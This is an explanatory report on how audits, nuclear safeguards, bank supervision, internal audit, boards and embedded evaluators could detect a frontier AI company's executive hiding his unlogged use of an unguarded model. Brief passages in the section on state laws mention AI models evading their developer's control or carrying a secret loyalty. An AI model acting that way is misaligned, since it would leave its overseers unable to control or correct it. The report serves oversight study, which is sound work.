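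The exercises are also about to become less independent. In April 2026 the commissioners approved a plan to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plant operators will then lead them while NRC staff observe. Observers can still report a weak mock attack, but management will have more influence over the test's difficulty. In June, the NRC (2026) proposed a wider revision of its security rules to make them more efficient and published a new draft of its guide to programmes against insiders.

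### When the suspect is a government

International nuclear safeguards go further, because the party under inspection is itself the suspect. Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to build them and must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check whether the government has diverted any of it. They compare the material in each facility with a simple calculation:

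*missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 80 kg left. If inspectors find only 70 kg, the missing 10 kg is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Measurements are never exact, so a small gap doesn't prove that material is missing. Inspectors also use seals and cameras to learn whether anybody has moved material between visits.

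The method works only on material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, much of it at undeclared sites, while the IAEA regularly inspected the declared ones. A company that leaves its research cluster out of an audit's scope creates a similar gap. The IAEA responded with an optional additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, sometimes at a few hours' notice.

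Inspectors also need somebody with the power to act on what they find. In 1992 the IAEA's samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. The dispute went to the UN Security Council, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### What carries over to access control

A security assessor could adopt the presumption that leaders may override controls without any new technology, and could run the related tests whether or not the chief executive seems trustworthy. Testing regardless of trust is also less awkward, because nobody has to explain why the assessor suspects a particular executive. Most of the audit procedures have a reasonable counterpart in security assessments.

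| Existing procedure | Counterpart for access to AI models |
|---|---|
| Test journal entries, including those that passed every control | Test changes to permissions and logging settings, including those with valid approval |
| Compare old estimates with what happened | Compare the reasons executives gave for past security exceptions with how they used the access |
| Ask for the business purpose of an unusual transaction | Ask why an executive needed an unguarded model, even if the right person approved it |
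| Count client assets on an unannounced date | Check on an unannounced date who has access and whose sessions the logs leave out |

Financial audits and nuclear inspections are weaker comparisons for security audits in one important respect, because they check accounts that have to balance. A company that invents a €10 million sale must also record €10 million in cash or in money that a customer owes. The auditor can then ask the bank or the customer, who keep their own records. Wirecard had to invent cash to match its false profits, and removing nuclear material from a store leaves the count short.

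The use of an AI model creates no such matching entry. If the administrator keeps the chief executive's sessions out of the logs, the remaining logs still look consistent, and no bank or customer has a copy of the missing entries. Without a record of those sessions, the assessor cannot compare the executive's stated reason with how he used the model. A company would have to create a second record, such as the computing power each session used, and keep it where the same administrator could not change it.

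## Examinations whose scope a supervisor sets

Management decides which systems a SOC 2 auditor examines, but a bank cannot limit a bank examiner in this way. Bank supervisors, the public agencies that oversee banks, have legal powers that commissioned auditors lack. These powers would make the chief executive's account easier to find, although supervisors have often been slow to act on problems they already knew about. The EU and several US states have recently passed laws on AI audits and evaluations, but the state laws give examiners much weaker powers.

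### What a bank examiner can do

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve divide federal supervision of US banks. They conduct a full examination of most banks every 12 to 18 months and keep examiners assigned to the largest all year.

A bank cannot refuse to let OCC examiners in. They may look into all of its affairs and question its officers under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination commits a federal crime. If AI companies had similar examiners, an examiner could ask the administrator in the example whether anybody's sessions were missing from the logs. He would risk prosecution by lying, and he could cite that risk as his reason for telling the truth about his boss.

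The supervisor sets the scope, so management could not keep the research cluster out of the examination by leaving it out of a description. Examiners also assess the leaders. Management is one of six parts of the standard US bank rating, and examiners following the FDIC's manual consider whether a "dominant official" has an unusual degree of control over the bank. The SOC 2 criteria include no equally direct assessment of leaders.

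The findings go to the bank's board and stay confidential. This lets examiners write bluntly without frightening depositors, but outsiders cannot tell whether the supervisor found a problem and ignored it.

Supervisors can fine a bank, restrict its business or remove its officers. For example, the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from growing between 2018 and 2025, after staff opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank's former chief executive, John Stumpf, accepted a lifetime ban from banking in 2020, more than three years after he resigned. To remove an officer, an agency generally has to show misconduct, either harm to the bank or a benefit to the officer, and either dishonesty or disregard for the bank's safety. An officer's use of an unguarded model for a single afternoon might not meet that test.

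### Reviews that combine public and private work

Some regulators use private reviewers, or inspect the private auditors instead of the companies.

| Review | Who chooses the reviewer | Who sets the scope | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examination | The supervisor, which uses its own staff | The supervisor | Mostly banks, through fees and insurance premiums | The supervisor and the bank's board |
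| UK skilled-person review | The regulator, or the firm with the regulator's approval | The regulator | The firm | The regulator and the firm |
| PCAOB inspection of an audit firm | The PCAOB, which uses its own staff | The PCAOB | Listed companies and brokers, through a levy | The audit firm and the SEC, with part of the report made public |
| FTC-ordered assessment | The company, usually with the FTC's approval | The order | The company | The FTC and the company |

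In a skilled-person review under section 166 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a financial regulator writes the questions and the firm pays an outside expert to answer them. The expert's contract must allow direct contact with the regulator. The expert may still hope to sell the firm other work later, but could also lose the regulator's approval for future reviews by writing a lenient report.

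One such review found widespread inappropriate treatment of struggling business customers at the bank RBS. A parliamentary committee published the review in 2018. The reviewer had asked the right questions, but the regulator then concluded that it could not discipline the managers, largely because this kind of lending was outside its rules.

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and chooses which of their audits to read, so a firm cannot offer only its best work. This check is weaker if the firm learns the choices in advance. KPMG, one of the largest firms, admitted that its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and had reworked some of the files. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over separate cheating on training exams.

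### Facebook and its assessor

The FTC-ordered assessment, the kind EY abandoned at Twitter, gives the company a larger role than the other three examinations do. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order that required an independent assessor to examine its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as the assessor.

PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to provide reasonable assurance. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned from the press that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. About 270,000 people had installed the app, which also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The public version of PwC's report has large redactions, so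 it is unclear how much PwC knew.

Although a regulator had ordered the review, PwC tested management's assertions about its own controls, as in a SOC 2 examination. A control can pass such a test and still fail to protect anyone. For example, if a control requires every developer to agree to a data policy, the assessor can confirm that they all agreed even if one of them sells the data anyway.

The FTC later alleged that Facebook had enforced its policies on developers inconsistently, and more leniently when a developer was valuable to it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 and accepted a new order, which changed the assessor's job considerably:

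- The assessor must gather and test evidence independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions.
- Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can have the assessor removed.
- The assessor reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors.
- The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must personally certify compliance and faces penalties for a false certification.

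Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it gave the company's officers immunity for their part in the earlier violations.

The new assessor seems to have been more critical. In 2023, when the FTC proposed stricter terms for the company, by then called Meta, it cited gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had found. Meta called the proposal a political stunt. But the order concerns users' privacy, so even an assessor who followed it perfectly would have little reason to ask whether Zuckerberg had used an internal AI model without logs.

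### Problems that supervisors found in time

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had lowered their rating of its governance in the summer of 2022 and started drafting an agreement to require improvements, but they still hadn't finished it more than seven months later.

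The review also describes something close to an executive-ordered bypass. The bank's model showed that it could lose more than its own limits allowed if interest rates rose. In April 2022, with little evidence, management changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. The bank then appeared to be taking less risk, although it held the same investments. An auditor who compared only the model's output with the limits would have seen an improvement.

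Michael Barr, who led the review, blamed part of the slowness on policies adopted under his predecessor, so his account of the causes is open to dispute. The number of findings and the dates are firmer evidence. The review also reported that the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

In March 2019 an intruder copied information on about 106 million people from Capital One's cloud systems. The bank learned of the theft in July, from an outsider's tip. In August 2020 the OCC fined the bank $80 million because it had moved major systems to the cloud without properly assessing the risks and had been slow to correct the weaknesses. The OCC did not allege that an executive had ordered anyone to bypass a control. Its examiners had the right to enter the bank throughout the period from the start of the move, around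 2015, to the fine in 2020, but the OCC issued its public order only after the theft.

Examiners may raise fewer such problems in future. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve formal criticisms mainly for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances, which a chief executive's missing logs would rarely do.

### Supervisors who grow too close to the companies

A regulator that comes to serve the industry it oversees has been "captured". Capture may happen without bribery, since examiners depend on a bank's staff for information and may want to work there later.

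Sumit Agarwal and colleagues measured a related problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Many US banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how both treated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks with more lenient state regulators were also more likely to fail, which suggests that the leniency wasn't just due to any better knowledge state agencies may have of local conditions. Rotating examiners would therefore be useful at AI companies too, because a second examiner could notice problems the first had learned to tolerate.

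There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, which makes regulatory capture more likely. Someone who can judge the access controls on a research cluster could probably earn far more at one of these companies than at the agency that examines it.

### The AI laws as of late 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to bank supervision. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

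However, the Act does not provide for a yearly examination of every developer. Its preamble also says the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that this covers the model in the example, though its argument would be weaker if the model were a version of one it already sold. The code of practice that accompanies the Act says companies should protect their models against insider threats, but it does not say whether executives count as insiders.

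Illinois passed the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that make very large models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but an auditor can still want the developer to hire it again the next year.

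The law sets the scope, so a company cannot limit the audit to one convenient product. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, which include writing and following a "frontier AI framework" that covers security for unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. But because the developer writes the framework, the auditor's reach depends partly on what the developer commits to in it. If the developer commits to logging all use of unguarded models, the auditor can report the chief executive's unlogged sessions as a deviation. Without that commitment, the auditor has much less basis for reporting them.

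The company could also amend the framework to exempt the chief executive, but it would then have to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. This is an improvement on a risk acceptance under ISO/IEC 27001, which he could sign and keep private.

The Illinois law does not name misuse by leaders, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers such misuse only in part. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three kinds of incident:

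- A model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This would apply whoever asked for the help, including an executive.
- A model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that a chief executive directed closely would seem to fall outside this wording.
- A model evades the control of its developer or user. A model that obeys the chief executive is not evading its user's control, though one with a secret loyalty might be evading the developer's.

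The security requirement covers "unauthorized" changes to or transfers of weights "by internal or external parties". An executive is an internal party but might also be the person who authorizes the change.

The auditor must also assess whether the developer has given senior staff enough power to carry out its controls. This assessment helps if a company neglects safety, but it treats senior staff as the people who make the controls work. The developer can forbid the auditor from taking notes or removing documents. The developer sends the state a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

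The whistle-blower rules are the part of the Illinois law most clearly written with leaders in mind. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. These protections cover employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents. The administrator in the example might not be one of them, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistle-blower law.

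California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Under the first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers do have one reason to take part, which is that a court may consider an audit as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from a model. An earlier draft, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had a new state commission write audit standards. The final law leaves each organization to propose its own methods when it applies.

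Starting in January 2029, the second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bans unregistered auditors from checking compliance with California law on AI systems. Auditors may not examine their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for a year afterwards. Auditors must report any material gaps in the evidence, which could include missing logs, but the report goes to the client. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following AICPA standards, so they would work much as they do in SOC 2 examinations.

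The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires no independent audit. Advocates wanted one in both the New York and California frontier AI laws, but neither kept it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The RAISE Act instead requires large developers to send a summary of their assessments of internal-use risks, normally every three months, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) points out that the office can write rules, so it may eventually ask for more than summaries.

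| Law | Who chooses the auditor | Who sets the scope | Does it cover misuse by the developer's leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, if it decides to evaluate a model | The Commission, within the Act | Not by name, and purely internal use may be exempt |
| Illinois | The developer | The law, with details from the developer's own framework | Not by name, and only for some kinds of harm |
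| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | No fixed scope | Not addressed |
| California AB 1405 | The client, from registered auditors | The state law that the audit concerns | Not addressed |
| New York | No audit required | No audit scope, though the law lists topics for the developer's framework | Not by name, with the same definition of catastrophic risk as Illinois |

No US state in the table gives its own officials a bank examiner's combination of powers. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical sites, and outlined a federal one for AI that would come closer. Its agency could inspect AI companies in person, run its own penetration tests and suspend a company's operations. They rate this option highest for security and most burdensome for industry.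 The ratings are their own judgements, since no such agency exists for AI.

### When the government wants the bypass

A supervisor is a poor safeguard if its own government asked the company to set the control aside. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had collected the call records of millions of Americans from telephone companies without court orders. Some of the companies disputed parts of the report. A member of Congress asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, to investigate. The commission's chairman replied that it could not, because the information was classified.

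Qwest, another telephone company, had refused the NSA's request because its lawyers doubted that the request was legal. Congress later gave immunity from lawsuits to companies that had cooperated with the agency's surveillance, which left the next company with less reason to refuse.

The AI laws leave a similar gap. Illinois and New York both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. Suppose a federal agency asks the chief executive in the example for unlogged access to the unguarded model, and he orders the administrator to provide it. The company could tell a state official that the exclusion applies. The official would then have to decide whether the activity was lawful, perhaps without being allowed to know what it was.

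A foreign supervisor would be harder for that agency to influence. But the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the European Commission would have no practical way to inspect classified American work.

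## Internal audit and the board as a check on executives

Internal audit is a team inside a company that checks whether the company's controls and risk management work, and reports its findings to the board of directors. The head of the team usually answers to an executive for everyday administration, such as expenses. The team is there all year, so it could notice the chief executive's account much sooner than a visiting auditor would. It can also take the finding to directors who can dismiss him, though he has some power over the team too.

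### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the head of internal audit

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) divide the main decisions between the board and senior management.

| Decision | Board | Senior management |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing or removing the head of internal audit | Authorizes it | Gives the board its views |
| The head's pay and performance review | Gives management its views | Decides, after asking the board |
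| Scope of the team's work | Approves it | Says what it expects from the team |
| Audit plan and budget | Approves them | Supports the team's work |

Because the board approves the scope, the chief executive cannot quietly leave the research cluster out, as he could in a SOC 2 examination. If he later tries to narrow the scope, withhold records or have a finding changed, the head of internal audit should treat this as a possible threat to the team's independence. The head must report any such incidents to the board at least once a year.

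The head of internal audit should also meet the board at least once a year without management present. Senior managers are normally told that these conversations took place, unless one concerned a senior manager's misconduct. In the example, the directors could therefore learn about the account before the chief executive knew anyone had found it. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an internal auditor's finding goes to "relevant management" instead.

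The rules on pay are weaker than those on dismissal. A chief executive who cannot unilaterally dismiss the head of internal audit may still be able to withhold that person's bonus. The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends that the head of internal audit report to the chief executive on administrative matters, because this gives the head enough status to challenge other executives.

It does recognize a conflict when the head of internal audit reports to a "non-CEO" boss. For instance, a head of internal audit who answers to the chief financial officer has a conflict when auditing the treasury that the same officer runs. The warning exempts chief executives for a practical reason, since every department ultimately answers to them and the team would otherwise have nothing to audit, but the exemption leaves out the conflict that matters most in the example.

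Companies can also weaken these arrangements openly. The board, management and the head of internal audit may agree that a condition is unnecessary, provided the head of internal audit records the reasons and what will compensate for it. In an organisation without a governing body, the "board" can mean the head of the organisation. Even in a company with a board, auditors may have no one to report to besides the company's head, as at Twitter when Elon Musk was its only director. The Chartered IIA, the profession's UK body, warns that a team with two reporting lines can lose its independence while appearing independent on paper.

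### Proposals for AI developers

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should adopt internal audit, an established practice, rather than invent a new one. He relies on the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the teams that build and sell the product. The second is the specialists who advise and challenge those teams, for example on security or law. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in daily operations. In the example, the administrator and the security staff who might question him all work under the chief executive, while the internal auditors also answer to the board.

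Schuett expects internal auditors to find risk management that doesn't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact point for whistle-blowers. The administrator could go to them instead of having to contact a director directly. Schuett also cites studies that associate internal audit with better fraud prevention and stronger controls. These studies come from other industries, and the association may arise because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that it depends on the auditors' skill, and that senior management can capture it.

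*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into four design choices. The last column of this table applies them to the chief executive's account.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off | Most useful for finding the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to audit | Models, the systems around them, or governance | Model tests give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest | Systems and governance together |
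| Who does the work | Employees, an outside firm, or both | Employees keep secrets inside the company, but outsiders look more independent | Both |
| How often | Yearly, more often, after an incident, or continuously | Frequent audits stay current but take up more staff time | Continuous automatic checks |
| What auditors may see | Policies, internal reports, interviews and incident records, or logs and code | Technical access gives better evidence but could cause leaks | Logs and system settings |

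A systems audit covers access controls and logging, while a governance audit covers who may make decisions or override a control. The company would need both, because the logs might show a gap without showing who was entitled to approve it, and a sound policy might have no effect on the live system. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that had documented security policies but failed to fix known weaknesses before hackers exploited them in 2017.

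They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. To protect secrets, the company could let only its own auditors, or even only the head, see the most sensitive material. This arrangement is weaker when a leader is the threat, because if only one person may read the logs of the most advanced models, the chief executive needs to pressure only that person.

Most companies audit their high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues think findings at an AI company could go out of date well before the next audit, and suggest adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Continuous auditing would suit the example better. Software that the administrator cannot switch off could check the research cluster's computing jobs against the logged sessions every day and alert the auditors to any job without a session.

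The proposal also has some support in European rules. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assessing whether their management of systemic risk works, and must report the results to the board or a similar body. They can choose whether to give that job to internal auditors. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025.

### Pressure to change the findings

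Larry Rittenberg, an accounting professor, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, studied how often executives interfere with internal auditors. Miller says they held 23 interviews at large companies, global organisations and government bodies, ran a focus group at a conference, and sent a short survey to heads of internal audit in North America. The survey included 494 audit heads, according to FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015).

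The Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015) reports that nearly 55% of the internal auditors surveyed said they had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area. Nearly 32% said they had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

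The study is more than ten years old and predates the current standards. "At least once" could cover a whole career, and people with a bad experience may have been more willing to answer. The figures also don't show how many auditors obeyed.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Ethics and Pressure* reports less pressure in a larger survey from the same period, with 14,518 respondents in 166 countries. According to Accounting Today's *Internal Auditors Confront Ethical Pressures*, 29% of the heads of internal audit had felt occasional or frequent pressure to suppress or change findings, compared with 20% of junior staff. The true gap may be smaller, because 14% of junior staff declined to answer and only 5% of heads did. Even the lower estimate suggests that a frontier AI company should expect its executives to put this pressure on its auditors sooner or later.

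Executives can punish auditors without dismissing them. One head of internal audit in Miller's account ignored an executive, reported the problem to the board, and afterwards was not invited to important meetings. In another case, an executive gave the chief executive and the board his own version of events before the auditor could give theirs. One chief executive refused, on a lawyer's advice, to meet the head of internal audit, to avoid learning about the problem directly.

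A budget cut is harder to recognize as punishment. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More With Less* (2026) reports that the share of North American teams with budget cuts rose from 11% to 19% between 2024 and 2025. Most of these cuts probably have nothing to do with unwelcome findings, which makes it easier for an executive to pass off a retaliatory cut as routine cost-cutting.

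### ByteDance's auditors and the journalists

Internal audit staff at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, misused their own access. In October 2022 *Forbes* reported that the company's internal audit and risk control department had planned to use TikTok to track the locations of particular Americans. ByteDance disputed the report. In December, after an outside law firm investigated, it admitted that employees had obtained the data of journalists, including a reporter at the *Financial Times*.

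The employees were trying to find out who was leaking company information. They looked at the journalists' IP addresses, which give a rough location, to see whether any of the journalists had been near ByteDance staff. They didn't find the leakers.

ByteDance said that nobody who took part in or oversaw the plan still worked there. *Forbes* reported that the company fired its chief internal auditor and that his boss, who reported to ByteDance's chief executive, resigned. The chief executive blamed a few individuals, and no public evidence shows that he ordered the search. The company later restructured the internal audit department and removed its access to US users' data.

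The same could happen at an AI company that gave its auditors unrestricted access to logs. A leader who wanted to know which researcher had spoken to a journalist could ask the auditors to find out, and the auditors would have a plausible professional reason to open almost any record. The company should therefore log the auditors' searches and have someone outside both the audit team and management review them.

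### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary agreement with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended during training and deployment.
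2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The fourth layer is the most useful in the example. If a company implements it properly, a finding about the chief executive would reach independent directors without going through him. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 guarantees this.

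But the Accord is about how models behave. In the text quoted by Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the controls concern "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and models must not hack systems "in unintended ways". The quoted text does not mention who inside a company may use a model without safeguards, or whether leaders' own sessions must be logged. "Areas like" leaves room for other risks, and a company that monitored its models' alignment carefully might detect a secret loyalty. The text less clearly covers a model that simply does what the chief executive asks. If he tells it to break into a rival's network, the hacking is intended, at least by him, so the rule against hacking "in unintended ways" may not apply.

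The second layer resembles internal audit, but the Accord doesn't say who appoints, pays or can dismiss the head of the team. It also names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, as Business Standard points out, so the companies have a lot of freedom over which outside evaluators they hire.

The Accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the same principles. Until a law requires the four layers, a leader who finds the board committee inconvenient can try to have it abolished and would mainly risk embarrassment.

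### Whether the board can act on what it hears

Internal auditors have exposed powerful executives by going to the board. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the US telephone company WorldCom, found that the company had disguised billions of dollars of expenses. The chief financial officer, who was also her administrative boss, had asked her to postpone the audit. She took the evidence to the chairman of the board's audit committee, who was reluctant to call a meeting. After he agreed to call one, he told her, "I'm about to blow up this company," according to *When Audit Committees Want to Hear No Evil From Internal Audit* in Internal Auditor. The board dismissed the chief financial officer, and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy within weeks.

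WorldCom's directors did not owe their seats to the executive they dismissed. At some AI companies, the leaders being examined have more influence over who sits on the board. The companies describe these arrangements in their own filings and announcements.

| Company | Who can choose the directors | Difficulty if a leader is the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, held about 61% of the votes in 2025 | He could replace directors who acted against him |
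| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders, together held just over half of the votes in its parent company in 2025 | The board could dismiss the chief executive, who is not a founder, but the founders could replace the board |
| OpenAI | Under the structure announced in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on both boards when the structure took effect |
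| Anthropic | Under the plan described in 2023, a trust whose members have no financial stake would come to elect most directors | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent |

Stock exchanges mainly judge a director's independence by employment, family and financial ties to the company. A director at Meta can pass that test and still need Zuckerberg's votes to stay on the board. The Accord's independent committee would therefore be a weaker check on Zuckerberg than on Google's Sundar Pichai, whose job depends on a board he does not control.

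A committee also needs the right powers. In September 2024 OpenAI gave an independent safety committee of its board the authority to delay the release of a model. Altman had been a member when OpenAI created the committee that May, but had since left. His departure made the committee more independent, but the power to delay a release would not stop a chief executive from using a model that the company had never planned to release.

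Directors also depend on executives for most of what they know. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had on several occasions given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside review had found that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety. Both statements can be true, because directors can lose trust in an executive without believing that a particular product is dangerous.

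That dismissal is the clearest test so far of whether the board of a frontier AI company can remove its leader. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but they gave the public no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

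The law firm WilmerHale carried out the outside review, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had decided quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns.

An internal audit report could have helped with part of this. Directors are in a much better position if they can show that the logs omit an executive at his own request, and that he has had a chance to explain, than if they can only say they have lost trust in him. Even then, the staff might have sided with Altman. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale at risk.

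## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Unlike internal auditors, they do not depend on the company's executives for their careers. They also spend weeks or months at the company, so they might notice unlogged sessions that a visiting auditor would miss. However, the companies chose the evaluators themselves and invited them mostly to study models.

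### How much deception an audit could catch

Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company says, so readers can be more confident in the conclusions. The last column of the table applies the levels to the example.

| Level | What the auditor does | Feasible in January 2026? | Chance of finding the chief executive's account |
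|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice | Low, because the company can leave the account out of what it provides |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading companies | Better, if an employee or a record contradicts management |
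| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and decisions | No | Better still, though somebody could have hidden it |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception by the company that would materially affect the result | No | High, if the unlogged sessions count as material |

An AAL-1 auditor has little means of detecting what a company hides on purpose. An AAL-2 auditor can check more but still has to trust that nobody is actively deceiving them. Both levels suit a company whose staff make honest mistakes. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out the kind of deception in which a leader tells an administrator to leave no trace.

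The levels concern deception by a company, though, and in the example most of the company is honest, so the chief executive has to deceive his own security staff as well as the auditor. An AAL-2 auditor who interviews many of the staff could therefore find the account without the methods of AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover a company's security practices, how it makes decisions about safety, and models that it uses only internally, which would help by bringing in the research cluster. They recommend automatic checks for "configuration drift" (settings that have moved away from their approved state), which could reveal a change to the logs within hours. But they suggest sharing the full report with the board and executives, so an auditor who suspects the chief executive would need to tell the board first.

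The leading companies were asked to run early pilots of AAL-3 audits. The arrangements announced since then give outsiders more access than most earlier reviews did, but none could rule out deception, because the company still decides what to withhold.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to let independent observers work inside the company. A month later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space there. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information (mainly confidential exchanges with lawyers) or the architecture of the models.

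Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to the French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, from Clubic. In return, the evaluators must not share what they learn, even with other METR researchers who work with Anthropic. The company withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for its rivals, though it says it will generally try to share details if the stakes justify it.

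METR has unusually strong rights to publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object without revealing the redacted material, so readers would at least know about the disagreement.

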